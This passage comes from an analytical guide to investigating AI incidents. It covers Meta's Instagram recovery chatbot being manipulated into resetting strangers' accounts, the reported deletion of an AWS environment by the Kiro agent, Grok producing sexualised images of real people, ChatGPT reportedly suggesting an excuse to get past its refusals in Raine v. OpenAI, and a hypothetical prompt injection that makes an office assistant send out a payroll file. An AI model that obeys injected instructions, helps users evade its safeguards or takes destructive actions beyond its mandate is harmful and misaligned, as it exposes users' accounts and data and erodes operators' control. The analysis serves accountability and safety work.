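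If that is right, the finding is that an intended check was missing. This is plausible, since few companies would knowingly send password resets to any address a stranger supplies, and Meta promised in the letter to repair that comparison of addresses. Still, a company lawyer wrote the letter after the event, and it cites no earlier design document or test.

The letter is also inconsistent about what "the tool" refers to. Its first sentence places the vulnerability in the "account recovery support tool", but two paragraphs later it says the tool "functioned as intended". Both statements can be true if the second refers only to the component that converses with users and the faulty code is in a system behind it. But a person locked out of Instagram deals with a single product, and that product gave accounts to people who didn't own them. Anyone quoting "functioned as intended" should state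 which component Meta meant.

Two records would test the explanation: the design for the recovery process, with the tests Meta ran before release, and the result of making the same request through Instagram's ordinary recovery page, on the version live in April. If the ordinary page refused an unfamiliar address and the chat accepted it, Meta is almost certainly right about the bug.

The design might instead show that Meta intended the assistant to attach new email addresses, which would be a deliberate permission with weak proof of identity. This is plausible because some people lose access to their old mailbox as well as their password and need to link a new one. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that treated relinking a lost email address as one of the assistant's normal tasks.

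Even if a bug explains the takeovers, Meta chose to let a chatbot handle account recovery all the way to setting a new password. Schneier (2026) emphasizes that choice in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*. Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application".

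The strength of that objection depends on which part of the system makes the decision. If ordinary code compares two email addresses and refuses when they differ, no wording in the chat can change the result, and a proper repair would stop this whole family of requests. Schneier's argument is much stronger where the model has to judge a user's claim, such as that the old mailbox no longer exists. Meta could send those cases to people or to a stricter procedure, but that would bring back the slow support that the assistant was supposed to replace. Isaac and Tan report that Meta credited its automated agents with a 30% rise in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

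A fair record would therefore have three entries: the compromise of users' accounts, a missing address check (according to Meta, though no design document has yet confirmed it), and a deliberate decision to let the assistant complete a password reset.

### After the announced fix

On Monday 1 June, Stone announced that Meta had fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access to their accounts the next day, and that people in the Telegram channels where the method had spread claimed it still worked.

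By then, according to the letter to Nebraska, Meta had switched off the support tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty route had produced, both on the day it discovered the takeovers. It had not yet repaired the address check, which it was to do before any relaunch. Isaac and Tan add that, according to the internal documents, Meta left all its products on and paused "one ongoing experiment", a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, while "all other entrypoints" stayed open. So "fixed" in that first week meant that Meta had closed one entrance, which was a reasonable emergency measure, but had not repaired the check.

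The Tuesday reports may not describe new takeovers. Some owners may have noticed only then that they had lost an account over the weekend. People selling stolen usernames had a reason to claim that the method still worked. Meta had also required a security check on every potentially affected account, which some owners might have mistaken for losing the account. But the takeovers may also have been new, if another entry point had the same flaw. Checking the reset logs could settle this quickly, because a single link sent to an unfamiliar address after the shutdown would show that the fix was incomplete.

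Meta wrote that the intruders could log in to accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* reports that several users said they had lost accounts with that protection on, and that Meta had not publicly explained whether the flaw could affect such accounts. If those users are right, the missing address check does not fully explain the account losses.

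The start date is uncertain as well. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that 404 Media found Telegram users discussing the vulnerability in March, weeks before the 17 April date in Meta's filing. The change history should show when the faulty code went live. If it went live in March, 17 April may only be the date of the earliest takeover Meta could find.

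Isaac and Tan include the Obama White House account, the most famous victim, among those taken over through the assistant. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that the account was hacked but denied that the hacker used the assistant. A permission baseline for the assistant would not help explain a takeover that happened some other way, so an investigator should check each account against the reset log before counting it.

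### The Cost Explorer interruption

Meta said that its AI agent had worked and that other code had failed. Amazon similarly attributed an interruption in December 2025 to a person's access rights rather than to the AI.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service was down for 13 hours. Amazon sells Kiro to customers and had been pressing its own staff to use it, with a target of 80% weekly use.

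Amazon replied that the newspaper was wrong and that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

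These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the Financial Times' sources described what the agent did and Amazon described why the action was possible. TechTarget notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it takes any action, and that users configure what it may do. It said the engineer involved had a role with "broader permissions than expected", which it attributed to how it had controlled the user's access, not to the AI acting by itself.

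### Whether "broader permissions than expected" rules out the agent

This explanation treats two controls as one. The engineer's role determines which commands the cloud service will accept, while Kiro's request for authorisation determines whether Kiro sends a command at all. An overly broad role doesn't turn off the request. So either Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, or somebody had configured it not to ask, or the request failed to appear. If Kiro did ask, the engineer may have seen the word "delete" or approved a vaguer plan.

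If someone knowingly approved the deletion, that would be user error in a fairly strong sense. If someone chose to let Kiro act without asking, that would be a deliberate permission, and if the approval request never appeared, that would be a missing check. Amazon's published statements don't settle which of these happened, but Kiro's settings and activity log from that day should.

Describing access as broader "than expected" also requires a document showing what was expected. If a written specification gave the role narrower rights, Amazon is right to call it "misconfigured". If nobody had written down what the role should cover, the engineer's access was an inherited default, and "than expected" describes how people felt about it afterwards.

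The missing peer review points more towards permissive design. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon's statement lists "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems) among the safeguards it added afterwards. This suggests that the organisation had not required review for this kind of access in December, and that its absence was not an administrator's mistake.

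Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", such access needs peer review. That supports Amazon's point that the weakness wasn't specific to AI, but it does little to excuse the weakness.

Amazon argues that any tool or person could have caused the same interruption. This is correct in that the role allowed whoever used it to delete the environment. But it doesn't show that the agent made no difference. That would be true only if an engineer with the same role and task would have been about as likely as Kiro to delete the environment.

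Let *q*ₖ be the chance that Kiro deletes the environment in that situation, and *q*ₑ the chance that an engineer working by hand does. If Kiro is the more likely of the two, the share of Kiro's deletions that exceeds what engineers would have caused is:

1 − *q*ₑ / *q*ₖ

If, to use invented figures, the chance of an interruption were 1 in 50 with Kiro and 1 in 1,000 with an engineer, the share of interruptions due to using the agent would be 1 − 0.001/0.02, or 95%. Every interruption would also have needed the broad role. If the two chances were equal, the share would be zero, and Amazon would be right to call the agent's involvement a coincidence, as Engadget reports it did. No public figures exist for either chance, but Amazon could estimate both by giving Kiro and engineers the same task many times on disposable copies of the system.

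The broad role shows that one control was too loose, but it doesn't rule out Kiro as a cause. As with the coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database, the harm needed both the access and the decision to use it that way. On the public evidence, the most defensible entry is a permissive or misconfigured role (which of the two is undetermined), no mandatory review, and a reported but unconfirmed decision by the agent to delete.

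The Financial Times' account also has weaknesses. Its sources were anonymous, and some Amazon employees doubted the company's push for AI tools, which may have influenced what they said. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but this could be hindsight because the employee said it in February. If the employee had written it in an email in November, it would be strong evidence that somebody knew of the risk and accepted it.

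Amazon's internal postmortem might resolve much of this. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's story, mentions that the company posted one. Fortune (2026) describes a separate set of failures in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. According to the Financial Times, internal documents had listed the company's AI initiatives as a factor, but somebody quickly deleted the reference. An investigator should therefore ask for the first version of the postmortem as well as the final one.

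### When the vendor answers that the behaviour is intended

The same argument can arise before anyone is hurt, when a security researcher reports a vulnerability and the vendor replies that the product is behaving as intended. "Intended" can mean at least three things here, so an investigator who finds such a reply in the files needs to work out which one the vendor meant.

The phrase can mean that a component followed its specification. Meta used it this way about its support tool, and critics such as Willison could accept that and still object to the specification. It can also mean that users are responsible for setting the limits. Amazon's remark that users configure what Kiro may do is an example, and Middleton's answer was, in effect, that an employer shouldn't leave so much to one engineer's settings. In its strongest sense, the phrase means that somebody considered this outcome and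 accepted it, which neither Meta nor Amazon claimed.

Suppose that in February, two months before the payroll leak, a researcher tells the assistant's developer that the assistant will send any file to anyone who asks. The developer replies that this is intended, because customers buy the assistant to answer outside requests, administrators can restrict the folders and addresses it uses, and a stricter default would block ordinary invoices. The researcher answers that most companies will never open the settings page, and that nobody who installs an office assistant expects it to disclose salaries.

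Both have a case, and the investigator can test some of it by checking whether the restriction existed in that version and whether it blocked the file when switched on. If either answer is no, the developer's main argument fails and the finding becomes a missing check. If both are yes, the next question is whether customers understood the default. The number who kept it is weak evidence, because it includes both customers who were satisfied with the default and customers who were unaware of it. A better test is to give a sample of administrators the documentation as it stood in February and ask them what the assistant would do if a former contractor requested the payroll file. If most of them get it wrong, the documentation did not tell customers what they were accepting.

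The reply would also make it hard for the developer to describe the April leak as an unforeseen bug. Before February, the open setting may have been a default that nobody had thought about. Once the developer has examined the report and answered that the behaviour is intended, it has chosen to keep that default, which makes the setting a deliberate permission on the developer's part.

If nobody passed the warning on to the company that installed the assistant, the finding for that company could still be that it left a default in place without reconsidering it. A report that only called the access "intended" would hide that the other party knew about the risk and the company did not.

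If the developer tightens the default after the leak, that isn't an admission that the old setting was a mistake, because companies also change things they still defend. Amazon, for example, said it added safeguards because it wanted to learn from operational experience, and maintained that the interruption had been minor. The February reply is better evidence of what the developer intended, because the developer wrote it before it had a leak to explain.

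## Judging whether a user misused the system

Someone who takes advantage of a permissive setting can still be guilty of misuse. In the payroll story, the departing employee misused the assistant even though the company had let it send any file to any address. But a company with an embarrassing leak has an obvious reason to blame that employee and end the inquiry there, so an investigator should test a finding of misuse as rigorously as a report of a break-in.

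### Five questions, in order

1. Was there a rule against this use when it happened?
2. Did the user know the rule?
3. Did the user intend the harm?
4. Did the user have to defeat a safeguard?
5. Could the developer or deployer have foreseen the use, and did either of them promote it?

A use counts as misuse only if a rule against it was already in place. For example, a handbook that forbids staff to send payroll data outside the company covers an employee who orders the assistant to send it. A line asking staff to "use the assistant responsibly" could cover almost anything, so it is little help in deciding whether a particular use was misuse. If no rule applied, the incident needs another explanation.

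Showing that a user knew a rule is harder than companies tend to assume. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot Grok don't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned where a user could sue, but it's a reason not to treat a click at sign-up as proof that someone knew a rule. A training session or an earlier reprimand is much better evidence. Knowledge of the terms matters less when the act is plainly wrong, such as selling colleagues' bank details.

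An employee who sent the payroll file to a private address to finish some work at home broke the same rule as the departing employee, but with a different intent. An investigator should count both cases as misuse, although Hoffmann counts only malicious ones. The investigator should also record the motive, because a careless employee needs training and a dishonest one may face legal action. The best guide to motive is usually what the person did with the output afterwards.

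An investigator should be able to tell from the activity log whether the user had to defeat a safeguard. They can count the refusals before the request succeeded and check whether the user lied to get past them. If a plain request worked the first time, the user did not have to defeat a safeguard.

Complaints, test results and reports of similar incidents from before the harm help show whether the use was foreseeable. Advertising does too, since a company that promoted a use can hardly claim it was unexpected.

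The answers don't add up to a score. The departing employee knew the rule and meant harm, but needed only one plain sentence. The right entry is misuse, with the company's open settings listed as a separate contributing factor.

### Why breaking the terms of use does not settle the cause

Companies write their terms of use so broadly that almost any harmful use breaches them. A breach is therefore about as likely when the product was badly designed as when it was well designed. Like a valid login in the payroll case, it is weak evidence because it fits every explanation about equally well.

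If xAI had deleted every line about sexual images from Grok's terms, the user could still have typed the same sentence and received the same picture. Those lines would have mattered only if they deterred people, and a rule that few users read and nobody enforces won't deter many.

Some breaches of the terms of service have nothing to do with the harm. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) reports that Grok altered pictures of women to undress them at other users' request. One of the women was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued xAI in New York. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had breached its terms of service by not suing there. Even if she did, the breach came after the images and can't have caused them.

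### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is built into X, Musk's social media platform. In late 2025, X users began asking it to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less. On 3 January, Reuters reported a "flood" of nearly nude images, some of them of minors, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). A backlash from governments around the world followed within days (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

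The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The 53% figure doesn't measure misuse, because some users may have been editing pictures of themselves, but it makes such images hard to describe as rare accidents.

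The company's first public position focused on users. *Elon Musk's Grok Faces Global Scrutiny for Sexualized AI Deepfakes* (Lhomedet and Tabahriti, 2026) reports that Musk said X would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content the same as people who uploaded illegal content. X referred the BBC to a statement from its Safety account that made the same comparison, according to *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026). Patrick O'Donovan, an Irish minister, also said that users were responsible, not X.

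The comparison with uploading is fair in that a person who asks for an illegal image of a child has done something gravely wrong, whoever owns the software. But it leaves out who made the picture. An uploader gives the platform an existing file, whereas here the user supplied a photograph and a sentence, and the company's own system generated the image and often posted it.

Some governments pursued both users and companies. India told X to punish offending users and to review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Malaysia announced investigations of users and a few days later said it would take legal action against X and xAI.

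### What the five questions give for Grok

Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored an American law against such images, said they violated that law and X's own terms. Many users must have known that altering a stranger's photograph to undress them was wrong, although some probably thought they were joining in a joke that everyone was making. Others intended to humiliate the person pictured.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised images when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented. Those users did not trick Grok about consent, so the evidence points to a problem with the product's safeguards.

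Whether the company promoted the use is disputed. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) says that Musk played into the trend and promoted it. Lawfare says he reacted dismissively and posted images of himself in a bikini, and notes that guardrails came two weeks after the controversy began. Two states' lawsuits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

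A spicy mode would show that somebody chose to allow sexual content, but not that anybody chose to allow sexual pictures of real people without their consent. To show that, an investigator would need design documents or test results from before December 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them. Removing a guardrail takes a decision, but a company may never build one simply because nobody thought about it. That would still be designed permissiveness, though of a more careless sort.

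On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The speed of the announcement suggests that such a limit was technically feasible in December, though Reuters' findings cast doubt on how well it worked.

For most of the images, users misused Grok and its makers had left it open to that misuse, but individual cases may differ. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. If the logs show that the user did this, misuse explains much more of that user's images than it does of a picture that Grok produced on a first plain request. The logs could also show that the safeguards amounted to a single refusal that the user got past on a second try. Outsiders can't check which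 is true, and the same difficulty left CSET unable to tell misuse from harm by design in 48 of its 200 incidents.

### Where the Grok proceedings stand

Regulators have mostly asked about the company. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it had submitted a special risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). A dated document can settle the second question. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one of them rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's absence from the annual reports makes it less likely that X wrote the special report, but doesn't prove that it didn't.

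The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. In January, the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, so the order could expire before the case ends unless the Commission extends it.

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on 14 October, narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, without making findings, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had no direct connection with the Grok reports. Ofcom will issue a provisional notice if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties. It aims to publish an update before the end of the year.

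Even a decision against X might reveal little about how xAI built the model, because the case is about X's duties as a platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) acknowledges that the Act has limitations in how it applies to AI chatbots.

French prosecutors said in January that they would investigate the deepfakes. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that a broader probe of X, over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, passed to investigating judges in May. The prosecutor has asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

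In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) says the states allege disregard for safety in building and launching Grok. According to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, they also allege that the company misled account holders with false assurances that their images would be safe on X. This second claim concerns what people were told, so it could succeed even if every image came from a user who broke the rules.

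A proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images is also going ahead, after a federal judge in California refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Musk's company was also challenging a Minnesota law against sexually explicit AI deepfakes, and Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that another federal judge refused to block the law the same month.

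### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco Superior Court. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger.

OpenAI replied in November 2025. It denied causing the death and argued that, to whatever extent ChatGPT had contributed, the cause was "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. It said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk long before he used it.

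The family's complaint describes the same conversations very differently. It says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content, and that nobody stopped the conversations. It also says that he got past some refusals by giving a false reason for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested the reason. An amended complaint from October 2025 alleges that OpenAI twice loosened the model's instructions about self-harm in the year before he died.

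Of the five questions, OpenAI's argument is strongest on whether a rule existed. It is weaker on whether the user knew about it, since few teenagers read terms of use. The question about harm fits this case poorly, because misuse normally means hurting someone else or breaking a duty, and this user was the person at risk. He did get past some safeguards, but if the product supplied the excuse he used, saying he "defeated a safeguard" leaves out the product's part in it.

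The case was heading for a jury when OpenAI filed its answer. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI involving the same dispute, all in the same county's court. One is over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Foreseeable misuse

American product law considers the product's design as well as whether the user broke a rule. In California, since the state Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a design can be defective in either of two ways. It may be less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses the product in an intended *or reasonably foreseeable* way, or its risks may outweigh its benefits, taking into account how practical a safer design would have been. A chair maker, for example, has to consider that people stand on chairs, even if the label warns against it.

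Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the defendant proves that it was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that falls short of this may still reduce what the defendant pays, because a jury can divide responsibility between the parties.

Under this test, OpenAI's terms are evidence both for and against misuse. A clause that forbids using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that there was a rule, but also that somebody at OpenAI had thought of the possibility. A classifier that flags messages about self-harm is further evidence that OpenAI had considered it, so it would be hard to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

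That doesn't decide the case for the family, since a company can foresee a danger and take reasonable steps against it. The more than 100 suggestions to seek help are evidence that OpenAI took such steps. The family would answer that OpenAI should have realized advice wasn't enough after it was repeated 100 times without effect. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The acknowledgment is relevant, but it came after the death, so it doesn't by itself show what the company knew in April, as internal test results from before then would.

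Whether something was foreseeable also depends on how specifically the parties describe it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may well be true, but it's much less plausible that OpenAI couldn't foresee that some user would discuss a planned attack with ChatGPT. A design has to serve everyone, so the general description is the right one for judging it. Judging whether staff should have warned somebody requires the specific description, because they can act only on what they know about that person.

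### The New York Times and the word "hacked"

OpenAI made an even stronger accusation against a user in February 2024, when it told a court that The New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached examples of ChatGPT repeating long passages from its articles. OpenAI said the examples took tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms and contained parts of the articles the newspaper was trying to get ChatGPT to reproduce. A lawyer for the newspaper replied that it had simply used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying.

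"Hack" is the wrong word under the definitions used so far. There was no compromise, because nobody took control of OpenAI's system or entered an account without permission. The newspaper arguably misused the system, if the terms did forbid such prompts. But it was trying to test the product, as security researchers do, and a rule against testing protects a company more than it protects the public. Whether the newspaper's actions violated computer-crime law is a separate question.

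The accusation also concerns a different question from the one in the lawsuit. Unusual prompting can explain why the model produced the text, but not how the text got into the model, because a model that had never learned an article would not continue it word for word for several paragraphs. An investigator could check this by turning off web search and giving the model the opening lines of articles published after its training ended. If it continued older articles exactly and the new ones only vaguely, the missing text didn't come from the prompts. In its own filing, OpenAI called the behaviour a bug that it meant to fix, which fits poorly with the claim that the newspaper was at fault.

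OpenAI's better point was that if only a determined tester can extract an article, ordinary readers aren't getting free copies and the harm from outputs is small. But something that happens once in 10,000 tries, which looks like a fluke in a test, would happen 100 times a day on a service that received a million such requests daily. Judging the harm requires knowing the rate among ordinary requests, which a tester's prompts don't show.

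The courts have not accepted the hacking allegation as a reason to end the case. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's main claims go ahead, including the claim that OpenAI shares responsibility when users obtain infringing text. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Stein did not find that the prompting was ordinary use. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The news publishers wanted the conversations partly to answer the claim that they had manufactured their evidence.

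A sample of that size is a good test. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contained no copied article at all, the true rate would, with about 95% confidence, be below:

3 / *n*

For 20 million conversations, the limit is about 1 in 6.7 million. OpenAI could then fairly call the newspaper's results anomalous, although there could still be up to 150 copied articles in every billion conversations.

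In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, but the court disagreed, noting that the prompts had been simple. The ruling was open to appeal. Its reasoning suggests that a long and contrived prompt might shift some responsibility to the user. Judging prompts this way is close to asking whether the user had to defeat a safeguard.

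### Blocking misuse without blocking legitimate use

To stop misuse, a developer has to refuse some requests, and will refuse some innocent ones by mistake. Hoffmann observes that general-purpose models are particularly easy to misuse because they do many things well. In 2023, for instance, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice generator. The same function can also give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs.

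How many innocent requests a filter refuses for each harmful one it blocks depends on how common the harmful ones are:

(1 − *h*) × *f* / (*h* × *c*)

Here *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and *f* is the share of innocent requests it refuses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of innocent ones. It then refuses about 111 innocent requests for every harmful one it blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does. It is a minor nuisance to someone writing a crime novel, but possibly a serious harm to someone in distress who had nobody else to talk to.

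This is why the Raine case is harder than the Grok case. Many people discuss suicide with a chatbot for good reasons, so refusing the subject would fail most of them. A more realistic alternative is for the chatbot to keep talking but respond differently as warnings accumulate, for example by bringing in a human, though each version harms privacy and trust in its own way.

With Grok, a developer could limit the filter to requests to undress or sexualise a real person in a photograph. If half of these requests lacked the subject's consent, even a rule that refused them all would block only one legitimate edit for each abusive one. Being refused a picture is also a smaller harm than having to live with an abusive edit, possibly for years.

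X's first restriction was much less well targeted. On 9 January Grok told users that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images on the platform. This probably reduced the number of abusive images and made the people who created them easier to identify. But it also blocked harmless requests from non-subscribers, such as for a picture of a castle, and still let subscribers edit photos of strangers to undress them.

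### Whether every preventable misuse is a design failure

Some critics would go further and say that if a developer could have prevented a misuse, the misuse is a failure of design. This view has considerable merit. Users are numerous and anonymous, while the developer can change the product for all of them at once. The developer also profits from the product. Blaming individual users would leave the product open to the same misuse by the next person.

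The strongest objection to treating every preventable misuse as a design failure is that all misuse is preventable, since a developer can always switch the product off. A company that had spent years on safeguards would get the same verdict as one that had built none, so it would have less reason to build them. Investigators would also be judging in hindsight, knowing which of many possible abuses had happened.

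The view also leaves out the harm done when filters block legitimate requests. Incident databases record the harm when a filter lets something through, but hardly anyone files a report when a nurse can't get an answer about a dangerous dose. A developer judged only by preventable misuse would keep tightening its filters, even as more people were refused help they needed.

Most people with access to Grok never asked it to undress a stranger. The users who did made a choice, and their victims have a claim against them as well as against the company.

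A more useful standard is whether a safer design was practical at the time, whether it would have stopped this misuse without burdening legitimate users too much, and whether the developer knew enough to see the need for it. If all three are true, the developer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its users. Grok appears to be such a case on the public evidence, though the design documents could change that. In Raine, the burden on legitimate users is a serious question, and the jury would need to hear which alternative design the family proposes. The departing employee's order is the easy case. Blocking payroll attachments to private addresses would have cost the company almost nothing, so the lack of a block counts against the company, but it doesn't excuse the employee.

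## Tracing contributing causes and checking the finding

The employee's order and the missing block on payroll attachments both contributed to that leak. Most investigations end with several true findings like these, but a list doesn't show which ones the harm depended on or how one led to another.

Accident investigators and engineers have several methods to work this out. The examples here use the first version of the payroll story, in which an outsider used an email to instruct the assistant to send the file.

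### Five whys

The simplest method came from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why the harm happened, then asks why that cause arose, and repeats this about five times until the answer is something an organisation can change.

1. Why did the payroll file leave the company? The assistant emailed it to an outside address.
2. Why did the assistant do that? A stranger's email told it to.
3. Why did it obey a stranger? The model treated text in the email as an instruction.
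4. Why did the model do that? The developer had not found a reliable way to stop it.
5. Why did the developer sell it anyway? Customers wanted an assistant that acts on their mail.

This chain ends with the developer. But after the second answer, a colleague might ask why the assistant was able to send that file. The administrator had given it access to the whole shared drive, following a suggestion in the installation guide, and nobody at the company reviews what software accounts can open. These answers are also true, but they lead to the company instead of the developer.

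Five whys takes an hour and requires no training, which makes it suitable for small faults with a single line of causes. But it follows only one branch, chosen by the person asking, so the developer's engineer and the company's engineer could both use it honestly and blame each other.

### The fault tree

A fault tree keeps all the branches. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works downwards, asking what had to happen to produce each event. An AND gate means everything directly below it had to happen, while an OR gate means any one event directly below it was enough.

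For the payroll leak, the top event is that the assistant sent the payroll file to an outsider. Below it is an AND gate with three branches:

- **The hostile email (*E*).** The outsider's instruction reached the model.
- **The assistant's compliance.** This has an OR gate. Either the model mistook the text for a legitimate instruction (*M*₁), or it recognised a stranger's instruction and obeyed anyway (*M*₂).
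- **The wide permission.** This has an AND gate. The assistant could open the payroll file (*R*), and it could send the file to any address (*S*).

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the tree is:

*T* = *E* ∧ (*M*₁ ∨ *M*₂) ∧ *R* ∧ *S*

A *minimal cut set* is a group of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were missing. This tree has two: {*E*, *M*₁, *R*, *S*} and {*E*, *M*₂, *R*, *S*}. The email and both permissions appear in each set, so the leak required all three, along with either *M*₁ or *M*₂. The hostile email, the assistant's compliance and the wide permission were therefore each necessary, but none was enough alone. An investigator can report this without knowing why the model complied, which the public record does not establish for EchoLeak.

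The result depends on how the analyst defines the top event. If it is "the payroll file leaves the company by any route", the tree starts with an OR gate over all four versions of the story. The assistant's ability to open the payroll file then appears in all four branches, and the hostile email in only one.

Engineers mostly use fault trees to predict what can go wrong. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use them to ask why something has gone wrong, drawing on Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality. The theory helps when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two strangers had each asked for the file that morning, and the assistant read both emails before sending it. If only one email had arrived, the assistant would still have sent the file, so by a simple "would it have happened anyway?" test, neither email counts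 as a cause. Some versions of the theory avoid this by testing each email as if the other had not arrived.

*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) notes that drawing a fault tree by hand is slow and prone to error. Fault trees also represent events better than standing conditions. For example, for years before the leak, nobody was responsible for reviewing permissions, and that condition is hard to place under a logic gate.

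### Causes above the assistant

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation, is designed to find such conditions. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, HFACS sorts causes into four levels. The investigator starts with the act closest to the harm and works upwards. Some details in the payroll entries below are invented.

| Level | Payroll leak |
|---|---|
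| Unsafe acts | The assistant sent the file on a stranger's instruction |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Strangers' emails and staff requests reached the model in the same form |
| Unsafe supervision | The administrator let the assistant send attachments that nobody checked |
| Organisational influences | Managers wanted quick replies and gave nobody the job of reviewing permissions |

Because the levels are fixed, a safety team can compare many incidents and see, for example, whether supervision keeps failing. But HFACS was made for human crews. In this table the assistant takes the pilot's place, so headings such as fatigue have no obvious counterpart. The developer, which trained the model and chose its defaults, has no level of its own.

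Ezell and colleagues' framework starts the causal chain with the developer's choices. System factors, such as training and the system prompt, combine with contextual factors from the particular use and lead to the model's cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the harm.

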